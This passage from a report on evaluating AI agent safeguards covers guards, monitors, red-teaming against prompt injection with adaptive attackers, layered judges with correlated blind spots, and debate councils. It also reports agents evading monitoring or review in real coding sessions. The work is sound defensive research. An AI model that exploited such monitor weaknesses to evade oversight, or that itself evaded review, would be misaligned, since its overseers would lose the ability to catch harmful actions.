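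| Type of task | Share of test | Share of real use | Marginal benefit | Needlessly interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 50% | 95% | 1 point | 2% |
| Changes to production systems | 50% | 5% | 20 points | 10% |
| **Average over the test** | | | 10.5 points | 6% |
| **Average over real use** | | | 1.95 points | 2.4% |

The benefit falls by more than four fifths, but needless interruptions fall by only three fifths. So a guard that looked clearly worthwhile in the test might not be worth running on every task, though it could still be worth using for changes to production systems.

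The results from Ji and colleagues show that the weights given to different types of task can even turn a gain into a loss. They measured how often the agent finished a task safely with auto mode and with permissions bypassed. Auto mode raised this rate by 15.6 points for restarting services, left it unchanged for deleting branches and cancelling jobs, and lowered it by 3.1 points for clearing out stored files. Weighting the four types equally gives an average gain of 3.1 points. If restarts made up 70% of a company's tasks and the others 10% each, the gain would be 10.6 points. If clearing out files made up the 70%, there would be a loss of about 0.6 points. Each type had only 32 requests, each run once, so the 3.1-point loss amounts to one task. The figures are therefore more useful as an example of weighting than as a measurement of auto mode.

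Reweighting doesn't correct spectrum bias within a type. If the test's production changes are more blatantly dangerous than real ones, the 20 points will be wrong whatever weight they get. Reweighting also can't estimate the benefit for a type of task that the test left out. And if one type is common in real use but has few test scenarios, its sampling error will dominate the result.

A company might estimate the shares by adapting the procedure from the 2026 study of 8,600 real coding sessions. The researchers wrote criteria, had a language model apply them to every session, and revised the criteria after reading some of the results. A second model then argued against each verdict of severe misbehaviour. The researchers were counting misbehaviour, but the procedure could also sort sessions by type, such as by whether the task involves a production system. The types should depend on the task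 and not on what the agent did, because a guard changes what the agent does.

The study found severe evasion of monitoring or review in 1.9% of the sessions from its public source, but many of those sessions had no review process to evade. If only a fifth had one, the rate among those would be 9.5%. A company estimating its own rate would multiply that figure by the share of its sessions that require review. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, so a few unusual people can distort the rate even in a large sample. Sampling users first, and then a few sessions from each, would limit this.

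The public source is *SWE-chat*, a collection of about 6,000 sessions from open-source developers. A bank's developers probably do different work, so the bank should take its shares from its own records. It may not need many records, because with 400 sessions from different users, an estimated share of 5% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. An error of that size would change the benefit in the two-type example by about 0.4 points.

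## Testing with attackers who adapt

Reweighting a test to match real use works if the agent would face the same dangerous situations with or without the guard. Attackers break this condition because they can try another prompt injection when the guard stops the first, so the attacks the agent faces depend partly on the guard. A guard that stops every attack in last year's collection might stop few of the attacks that people would write after studying the guard.

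### Fixed, transferred and adaptive attacks

Evaluators get their attacks from three kinds of source, and the resulting success rates estimate different things:

| Attack set | Origin of the attacks | What the success rate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A published collection, the same for every system | Resistance to known attacks |
| Transferred | Attackers refined them against another system | Risk from people who reuse what worked elsewhere |
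| Adaptive | Attackers refined them against the system under test | Risk from people who target this system and can practise on it |

Developing attacks for the specific model being tested can greatly change the result. The US government's guidance on testing agents against prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking, is a technical blog post, not a formal standard. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, describes tests of a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model on AgentDojo. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's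 other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know exactly which environment the agent works in.

Neither test included a guard, but the results show how the choice of attacks limits the benefit an evaluator can measure. No guard could have reduced the old attack's success rate by more than 11 percentage points, because the agent already resisted the other attempts. A fixed attack set can also make a guard look more effective than it is, since the guard's developers may have tuned it on the same or similar attacks.

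Results from transferred attacks are harder to interpret because they depend on which system the attacks were developed against. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence of safety if the attackers practised on an easier target. The same probably applies to guards. Attacks that people refined against an unguarded agent may fail against a guarded one only because nobody had tried to get past the guard.

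Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include a direct comparison of two attackers. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and ran it unchanged against newer ones. It later built a stronger attacker with longer training and more varied attacks. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results for both, with and without the probes that scan incoming content for planted instructions. Each attacker made 200 attempts per scenario. These are the results for two models with extended thinking switched on:

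| Model and attacker | Successful attempts, without and with probes | Scenarios with any success, without and with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, older attacker | 2.68%, 0.39% | 27 of 40, 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, stronger attacker | 90.93%, 18.21% | 40 of 40, 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, older attacker | 0.30%, 0.09% | 7 of 40, 5 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, stronger attacker | 19.47%, 15.76% | 36 of 40, 35 of 40 |

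For Opus 5, the probes lowered the attack success rate per attempt by 2.3 percentage points against the older attacker and 72.7 points against the stronger one, while the risk ratios were fairly close, at 0.15 and 0.20. But the ratio doesn't always carry over from one attacker to another. For Sonnet 5, the probes prevented 70% of the older attacker's successes but only 19% of the stronger attacker's.

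Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test under highly permissive conditions. Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target and risks detection with every attempt. The 18.21% therefore doesn't predict how often attacks on Opus 5 will succeed in use, but it does show that the 0.39% depended on the attacker as much as on the probes.

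These tests also seem to show that a safeguard against one danger increased exposure to another. In the earlier card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the older attacker succeeded 0.56% of the time without probes, compared with 2.68% in the later card. The later tests included classifiers for cyber and biology misuse, which pass suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. That model is easier to attack, with a success rate of 7.03% in the earlier card. Sonnet 5 had no requests passed to another model in this test, and its rate stayed at 0.3%. The classifiers most likely caused the nearly fivefold increase for Opus 5 by passing some of its requests to Opus 4.8.

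### Giving both arms the same attack effort

When attackers adapt, the two arms of a paired experiment no longer face the same attacks, as happened in *Agenra*. The experiment should instead equalise effort by giving equally skilled attackers in each arm the same time, number of attempts, feedback, knowledge of the system and starting collection of known attacks. The difference in harm then measures how much the guard adds against people who try equally hard to beat each system.

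Suppose red teamers spend 100 hours on an unguarded agent and find attacks that succeed 40% of the time. The company installs a guard, reruns those attacks and measures a 4% success rate, so the guard appears to cut the rate by 36 percentage points. If the red teamers then spend 100 hours on the guarded agent and reach 25%, the reduction is only 15 points. A company can also underestimate its guard. If its red team reached 25% on the guarded agent, but it tested the unguarded one only with old attacks that succeed 10% of the time, it would conclude that the guard made things worse.

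In public competitions, participants choose their own targets, so some targets can easily get more effort than others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked agents running 13 models. The organisers gave the models different false names for each participant and listed them alphabetically by those names, with the first as the default target. This made the default effectively random, which evens out where people start but doesn't control how long they persist with a difficult target. To compare a guarded agent with an unguarded one, organisers could randomly assign participants to one or the other and give everyone the same number of attempts.

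Gray Swan has turned attacks from these competitions into a benchmark, which raises a similar problem because models that were targets in the competition face attacks written for them, while the rest face attacks written for other models. Anthropic now leaves the former targets out of its comparisons for this reason. Newer contests also test more of the system around the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week bug bounty for prompt injections against production agent harnesses. A bounty on the guarded product alone can find its weaknesses, but measuring how much the guard adds would also require a bounty on the unguarded product, with equal prizes.

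### Success against the number of attempts

An attacker who fails may try again, so a success rate needs a number of attempts next to it. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here is what happens to an invented guard that lowers p from 10% to 2%:

| Attempts | Success without guard | Success with guard | Marginal benefit | Risk ratio |
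|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 8 points | 0.20 |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 47 points | 0.28 |
| 50 | 99% | 64% | 36 points | 0.64 |
| 200 | 100% | 98% | 2 points | 0.98 |

The guard is equally effective on every attempt, but it looks excellent after 10 attempts and useless after 200. An evaluator who reports only one row can therefore support almost any conclusion by choosing which one.

The formula estimates missing rows poorly because real scenarios differ in difficulty. CAISI repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The evaluator has to run the repeats and average the results over scenarios.

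Even a test with many attempts per scenario can rest on very few scenarios. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attack attempts succeeded without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages fit 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic used for such tests in later cards. If this test also used 14, the 21-point benefit is a difference of three scenarios. Even if those three were the only scenarios where the outcome changed, and all favoured the safeguards, an exact McNemar test would give p = 0.25.

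An evaluation also needs to define what counts as an attempt. In the competition with 464 participants, 8,648 attacks succeeded. That is 12.8% of the attacks people submitted for scoring but 3.2% of their conversations with the agents.

How many attempts a company should plan for depends on the attacker. Someone who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes gets a thousand attempts, though each is against a different user. Someone who wants one company's files may get only a few before an alarm goes off. Tests that start every attempt afresh give the architecture no credit for that alarm. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and otherwise leads to the attacker being shut out with probability d, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

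s / (s + d)

With s at 1% and d at 20%, this is about 5%. Without the alarm, 200 attempts would succeed 87% of the time.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic commissioned an evaluation from Trajectory Labs, with ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. It used transferred attacks, which the researchers had refined against Claude Opus 4.7, a model not among those tested. The researchers withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or data theft. The researchers tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. Both products used the same simple browser connection, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

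| Agent | Attack success without review | Attack success with automatic review | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% | 13.2 points | 69% |
| Claude models, average | 0.09% | 0% | 0.09 points | 100% |

The test can't show whether Claude's auto mode is a better reviewer than Codex's, even though its relative reduction is larger. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are consistent with 137 successful attacks in 720 attempts without Codex's reviewer and 42 in 720 with it. Even if we count each scenario as one observation and ignore the pairing, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 3 to 24 percentage points, so Codex's reviewer very probably helped against these attacks.

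For Claude, the 0.09% is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts (720 for each of the three models). A drop from two successes to none could easily be chance. By the rule of three, zero successes in 720 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.42%, and zero in 2,160 with a rate of up to 0.14%. Both limits are above 0.09%, so the guarded rate could be just as high as the unguarded one. Allowing for repeated runs of the same scenarios would raise the limits. Detecting a fall from 0.09% to zero with 80% power would take about 8,500 independent attempts per arm.

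Stronger attacks would be an easier way to learn more. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports an internal test with 110 browser scenarios, which also used attacks first developed against Opus 4.7. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 10 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. A split of 10 to 0 gives p = 0.002, so auto mode clearly helped. The split was 7 to 0 for Opus 5 (p = 0.02) and only 2 to 0 for Sonnet 5.

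But no customer can choose the baseline in that test. The agents ran in Claude Cowork, where the probes are always on for customers, and Anthropic switched them off for the comparison. Someone deciding whether to turn on auto mode there needs to know how much it adds on top of the probes, which could be much less than it added in the test.

Nobody refined the attacks against Codex's reviewer, so the 69% reduction may not hold against attackers who refine theirs. OpenAI also released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results in August, and the new version could do better or worse.

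### Find, fix and retest

Apollo Research's work on auto mode had a different purpose, which was to improve the classifier and check that the improvement was real. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that the classifier had missed. Anthropic then revised the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.In Apollo's retest on a held-out set, as mentioned earlier, the revised classifier caught about half of the old misses and lost about 2% of the old catches. Over the shared and held-out sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-out result is better evidence, because Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the shared attacks. If the original miss rate on the held-out set was also 12%, the new rate there would be

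0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 0.078

That is slightly worse than 7%, though the difference could come from rounding. The calculation also shows why a retest should include the old successes as well as the old failures. Retesting only the old failures would have suggested that the miss rate had halved, when it had fallen by about a third.

Apollo built the attacks to expose the classifier's weaknesses, and Anthropic considers them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% isn't a miss rate for ordinary traffic. The miss rate can be higher for less malicious actions, because blatant malice can be easier to recognise than a well-meant action that goes too far. Auto mode's miss rates were 17% on real overeager actions and 81% on ambiguous maintenance requests. The exercise also doesn't measure the classifier's marginal benefit, because Apollo supplied the harmful actions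 and there was no unguarded agent to show how often it would have taken them.

The published results also omit false holds, which may have risen as the classifier became stricter. According to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), a monitor can step in when an agent first makes a risky change, which blocks a lot of work that would never have done harm, or wait until the agent runs or publishes the change, which leaves fewer chances to stop it. Retesting on harmless actions as well would show whether a revision had raised or lowered the rate of false holds.

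A held-out set is also useful for only one round of testing. Once the developer has studied the failures it revealed, the next revision needs new attacks. Apollo plans to repeat such campaigns periodically, for instance when a company releases a new version of its monitor.

### Attack success alongside useful work

*MAS-Guard*, published by researchers at Oracle, formally requires a guard to have the lowest possible attack success rate while still letting users get their work done. The guarded agent's completion rate on harmless tasks must be no lower than the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for the unguarded agent's rate.

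The researchers compared nine guards on six benchmarks. These are the overall results with GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent:

| Guard | Attack success | Enough harmless work done? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | (baseline) |
| MAS-Guard | 4.8% | Yes |
| FIDES | 8.2% | No |
| Delimiter | 9.0% | No |
| ToolSafe | 10.6% | No |
| AgentDoG | 13.0% | No |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 19.1% | No |
| LlamaFirewall | 22.1% | Yes |
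| Sandwich | 26.3% | Yes |
| ACI-Sentinel | 27.8% | No |

LlamaFirewall ranks seventh of the nine guards on attack success alone, but second among those that preserved enough useful work. Control evaluations, in which a red team plays a deliberately untrustworthy agent, also score an oversight architecture on both safety and usefulness.

The condition is easier to pass in a smaller test. If the unguarded agent completes 70% of harmless tasks, the minimum needed to pass is about 68% with 1,850 such tasks, the total here, but about 61% with 99. It would be better to decide beforehand how much lost work is acceptable, say 2 percentage points, and require enough data to rule out a bigger loss.

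The overall attack success rate also combines very different harms. More than a third of the attacks come from the OverThink benchmark, where an attack succeeds if it makes the agent use far more computing for its reasoning. MAS-Guard cut the success rate of these attacks from 34.5% to zero, which accounts for more than half of its overall benefit. On the other five benchmarks combined, the rate fell from 23.0% to 7.5%, a reduction of 68%, compared with 82% across all six. For this reason, CAISI recommends reporting results for each kind of attack. Its own average of 57% covered everything from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files.

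The 4.8% comes from tests that gave the guard more opportunity to adapt than the attackers had. The Oracle researchers used a language model to write MAS-Guard's policies from each benchmark's documentation and a sample of its cases, separate from those in the final test. The attacks came from existing benchmarks and were not tailored to MAS-Guard.

The researchers measured useful work only in episodes without an attack. If a guard responds to an attack by ending the episode, it gets full credit for safety and no penalty for the unfinished job. An attacker who can't steal a company's data could still bring its agent to a halt, and the guard would be scored as successful. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of coding products by also checking for finished work in every attacked run.

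## What each added layer or council member contributes

Most guards in real products are several safeguards working together. Auto mode, for example, combines fixed rules, a probe that scans incoming content and a classifier with two passes. A company that wants to add another layer, or another model to a council, needs to know how much more harm the addition would prevent. The new safeguard's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide, because it may catch only what the others already catch.

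### When miss rates multiply

Suppose any layer can block an action by itself. A harmful action then gets through only if every layer misses it. The share of harmful actions for which this happens is the *joint miss rate*. If the layers' errors are independent, it is the product of their separate miss rates:

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × ... × mₖ

Two layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 1%, and three would miss 0.1%. This multiplication is the main statistical argument for stacking safeguards.

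Errors are rarely independent, though, partly because some harmful actions are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 70% of harmful actions are blatant and 30% are subtle, and each of two monitors misses 2% of the blatant ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Each monitor then misses 10.4% overall, so multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 1.1%. But even if their errors are independent within each group, they will both miss

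0.7 × 0.02² + 0.3 × 0.30² = 2.7%

Monitors with similar training may also share blind spots, which would raise the joint miss rate further. For two layers with the same miss rate m, and a correlation r between their misses,

joint miss rate = m² + r·m(1 − m)

When misses are rare, the second term makes up most of the joint miss rate even if the correlation is weak. If m is 1% and r is 0.1, the joint miss rate is 0.11%, about eleven times the 0.01% expected if misses were independent.

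### Rules and judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested the multiplication argument on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One of the five layers was a set of 174 text patterns, including some for dangerous commands. The other four were judges, language models that read each action and gave a verdict: GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

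| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Opus missed 59 of the harmful actions. The rules missed 7 of those 59, or 12%, which is about their usual rate. Haiku missed 29 of them, or 49%, nearly five times its usual rate. The correlation between the two judges' misses is 0.43.

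To compare stacks whose layers differ in accuracy, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is √(m₁m₂). The result is the number of independent layers, each with a miss rate of g, that would have the same joint miss rate. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105, so

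ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = 1.3

The second judge therefore adds about a third of an independent layer. The same calculation gives 2.06 independent layers for the rules and Opus.

The number of equivalent layers can be misleading when the layers differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose one layer misses 5% of harmful actions, and another misses 50%, including everything the first one misses. The second layer adds nothing, yet the formula gives 1.6 equivalent layers. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value for each stack, which is 1 only if the layers have equal miss rates.

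Every pairing of the rules with one judge was worth more layers (1.8 to 2.1) than any pair of judges (1.2 to 1.6). Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. A DeepSeek judge paired with any one of the other four was worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

Rules and judges may not be independent elsewhere. The rules' developers had tuned or patched them on two of the three sets of actions in the study. On the third, which covered areas such as cloud identity and databases, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions. Yang also tested 558 risky command snippets from another research team. Every layer missed most of them, and the rules and judges were about halfway between complete overlap and independence. A formal test on the main data could not establish independence, although it found no clear sign of correlation. An attacker targeting the whole stack would also look for actions that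 both the rules and the judges miss.

The individual miss rates were much less stable than the pattern across pairs. When Yang repeated the test with an older version of Sonnet, it missed 21 harmful actions instead of 95 but raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions instead of 4. The equivalent layers still distinguished the two kinds of pair. In the main test, a different version of Opus from the one requested had answered 50 of 112 batches, and usually only the log of which model served each call showed this.

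### Is an escalation a catch or a miss?

The judges could also refer an action to a human, and the figures above count such an escalation as a catch. GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other layers escalated 2 to 17 each. Counting escalations as misses changes the results considerably:

| Result | Escalation counts as a catch | Escalation counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
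| Correlation of GPT-5.5's misses with other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Equivalent layers, GPT-5.5 and one Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Harmful actions GPT-5.5 catches that three Claude judges miss | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which rules and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang describes these as five reversed conclusions, although some changed more in strength than in direction. In every case, counting escalations as catches had made GPT-5.5 look better. Without that scoring rule, the same verdicts made it an ordinary judge rather than the most accurate by far.

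Neither way of counting is right in general, because the outcome depends on the person who receives the escalation. If reviewers stop a share h of the harmful actions sent to them, then

miss rate = share allowed + share escalated × (1 − h)

GPT-5.5 allowed 1.4% of harmful actions and escalated another 8.4% to human reviewers. If those reviewers blocked only 13.6% of the escalated actions, the rate at which Anthropic's 1,053 testers blocked dangerous commands, the overall miss rate would be 8.7%. People may pay more attention to an action that a monitor has flagged, so h, the share of escalated harmful actions that reviewers block, could be much higher. An evaluator who can't measure h should report the miss rate at both extremes of h.

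### Removing one layer at a time

The most direct way to measure what a layer adds is to remove it and see what gets worse. This is its *leave-one-out* contribution:

contribution = joint miss rate without the layer − joint miss rate of the full stack

Yang's counts make it possible to calculate this for four judges, with and without the rules. The table shows how many of the 560 harmful actions get past every remaining layer, with escalations counted as misses:

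| Layer removed | Missed by the remaining judges | Missed by the remaining judges and the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 4 |
| A Claude judge | 25 | 3 |
| Another Claude judge | 22 | 3 |
| The third Claude judge | 19 | 2 |
| The rules | (not present) | 19 |

GPT-5.5 adds 13 catches to a council of four judges, but only 2 when the rules are also present, because the rules catch the other 11. One of the Claude judges adds none, with or without the rules. The rules add 17 catches to the full stack, more than all four judges' leave-one-out contributions combined. The counts in the last column are too small to rank the judges reliably.

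A layer's own accuracy doesn't predict these contributions. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the pack caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Nearly all of the improvement was on cloud-related actions, and all four judges had already caught every one of those that the pack newly caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions, but for each group of three judges it still caught two or three actions that the group had missed. The full rule layer caught 17 to 28 such actions per group, so accuracy matters, but only on the actions that the other layers miss.

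Leave-one-out contributions can also make an essential safeguard look dispensable. The Haiku and Opus judges together caught 531 harmful actions when escalations counted as catches. Both judges caught 471 of these, and each caught 30 that the other missed, so removing either one loses only 30 catches. A company that removed both because each contributed only 30 would lose all 531. It has to measure the remaining layers again after each removal.

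The order of the layers also affects their apparent value. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for financial analysis in which critic models review an agent's work in sequence. In 392 of 522 sessions, the work failed to pass the first time. The first stage, which checked code and charts, dealt with 344 of these. The final critic caught 7 of the remaining 48 (15%), and users rejected the results of the other 41. The final critic saw only what the first stage had let through, and it might have caught far more if it had gone first.

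Vijayaraghavan and colleagues multiply the share of sessions with errors by the share that escaped each stage, and note that the result matches the 7.9% of sessions that users rejected. They assume that the stages' errors are independent, but the match doesn't support this. They measured the final critic's rate on the sessions that reached it, so the product would match either way. Testing independence would require running every critic on every session. They also couldn't tell how often the critics rejected good work, so some of the 344 may have been false holds.

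All of these figures measure detection, because Yang's actions were written test cases and there was no agent that could try another route after being blocked. To measure how much harm one layer prevents, researchers need to run whole episodes with and without it, as Zhu and colleagues did in their tests of coding products.

### False holds add up

When any layer can block an action, a harmless action goes ahead only if every layer allows it. If the layers' false holds are independent, the combined rate is

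1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)...(1 − fₖ)

For small rates, this is close to their sum. Five layers that each hold 2% of harmless actions would together hold 9.6%.

Correlation between layers helps with false alarms, because two layers that hold the same harmless action interrupt the user only once. On 246 harmless actions, Yang's rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms. They shared six, so the pair raised 28 (11.4%) instead of 34. The rules shared at most one false alarm with each of the other four judges. A layer that errs on different actions from the rest is the most useful for catching harm, but almost all of its false alarms add to the total.

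A council can reduce this problem by requiring more than one objection, at the cost of more misses. Here are the results for three independent judges that each miss 10% of harmful actions and hold 5% of harmless ones:

| Rule for blocking | Miss rate | False-hold rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any judge objects | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| At least two object | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three object | 27.1% | 0.01% |

The best rule depends on the base rate of harm and how disruptive each false hold is. In this table, majority voting misses less harm than a single judge and produces fewer false holds, but that advantage shrinks as the judges' errors become more correlated.

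### How many votes a council really has

For councils that vote, a common measure of overlap is the *effective number of votes*. Suppose k judges each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r. The variance of their average error has k terms of σ² and k(k − 1) terms of rσ², all divided by k²:

variance = σ²[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

With n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

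effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

This is the design effect from the section on sample size, applied to judges instead of repeated runs. As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, so adding judges with the same average correlation cannot raise it above that limit.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven model families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges had

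9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes

The limit for a larger council of this kind is about 2.6, and any five of these judges already provide almost 2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the council by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Judges' errors might overlap less when the right answer is clearer.

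Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found less overlap among ten judges, made up of five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges chose the better of two responses. With an average correlation of 0.206, they had 3.51 effective votes. That doesn't make them a better council than Kohli's, because the formula doesn't take accuracy into account. A comparison on 400 pairs of responses illustrates this:

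| Council | Average correlation | Effective votes | Average accuracy of its judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five open-weight models | 0.18 | 3.75 | 63% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | 0.19 | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

The three frontier models, from three companies, had the fewest effective votes and the most accurate majority. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the mixed council did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three frontier models, though the gap is only about ten pairs and could be due to chance. Effective votes are useful for judging how much to trust agreement. When GPT, Claude and Grok all approve an action, their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent approvals would be.

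The same problem affects evaluations that use several judges to label outcomes. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether one set of responses was better than another. In 28% of the samples on one topic, the difference was significant when they counted each judge's vote as a separate observation, but not when they counted each pair once.

### Giving one model the same computing

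The equal-computing baseline applies to councils as well as to whole architectures. A single model given as much computing as the council can answer many times and take the majority answer, reason for longer, or review its own work.

*PACE* gives a rule for comparing a council with a single model when the two don't use exactly the same amount of computing. The comparison can show that the council helps only if the single model used at least as much computing as the council. If the single model does equally well with the same amount or less, that is enough to show that the council doesn't help.

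The number of calls is a misleading measure of computing because models in a debate also read each other's messages. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round debate among three models with nine independent answers from one model. Both generated about the same amount of text, but the debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes a stricter method for agents, which gives each system the same limit per episode on the tokens it generates, including hidden reasoning and messages between agents. The system receives a warning when its allowance is nearly gone, and the episode ends when too little remains for another call.

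Whether debate appears to help can also depend on which single-model method it is compared with. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), debate beat a single long chain of reasoning by 0.2 to 9.9 percentage points across four combinations of model and task. When debate was compared with a vote over repeated answers from one model, at six matched token limits, the difference ranged from −0.4 to +0.7 points, which is within the noise. An evaluator who compared debate only with longer reasoning would have credited it with a gain that came from having several attempts.

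For oversight, the thresholds of the council and the single judge also need to be adjusted so that both have the same false-hold rate. A council that blocks whenever one member objects will usually miss fewer harmful actions than one judge, but so would a single judge with a stricter threshold. Comparing miss rates at the same false-hold rate shows whether the council is better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

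### Debate at matched budgets

Most matched comparisons find little or no benefit from debate. *PACE* reanalysed nine studies of multi-agent systems. In 123 cases, a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the system was compared with repeated sampling. Across the comparisons with sampled or resource-matched baselines, multi-agent systems were 4.2 points less accurate on average. However, six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average does not represent the whole literature.

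Individual studies show the same pattern. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks but had no advantage over nine independent answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, a Qwen model scored 61.0% on hard arithmetic when copies of it revised their answers alone and 58.8% when they debated. Debating also took more than three times as many tokens. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate over voting, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

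*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested systems on questions that require several facts, giving each system the same number of tokens for reasoning. Debate averaged 37.0% and a single model 29.0% with 100 tokens, but with 500 tokens debate averaged 38.0% and the single model 39.0%. At every budget above 100, the single model was best or statistically tied with the best. Tran and Kiela argue that messages between agents can't contain more about the answer than the full context does, because they are derived from information the agents already have. Several agents could still do better when one model uses a long or noisy context badly, and the record of a long agent episode might be such a case.

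Councils could also help if their members see different evidence. *PACE* tested this by dividing clues among five copies of a small Llama model. When the copies debated, they found the right answer 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote among copies that each saw part of the evidence and used about as many tokens. But guessing would have scored 25%, and a single model given all the clues scored 92.5%. If one monitor can read the whole record, splitting it among several may only add the problem of combining what each one saw.

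One of the nine studies that *PACE* reanalysed, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), did show a modest advantage for systems with several agents at comparable amounts of computing. It plotted accuracy against computing time per task for debate, repeated sampling and other methods. According to *PACE*, systems with several agents were ahead by an average of 2.0 points in the two comparisons it took from that study, though it read these from published curves without matching the computing for each question.

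Results for judges are mixed too. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Every debate did worse than its strongest member alone. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested a three-agent panel that checked whether evidence supported a claim. Across six datasets, the panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 points below a single judge's to 8.5 points above it, but the panel and the single judge used different model variants. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that three rounds of debate raised a safety judge's kappa from 0.57 to 0.73. The debate cost more than three times as much as judging without it, so some or all of the gain could have come from the extra computing.

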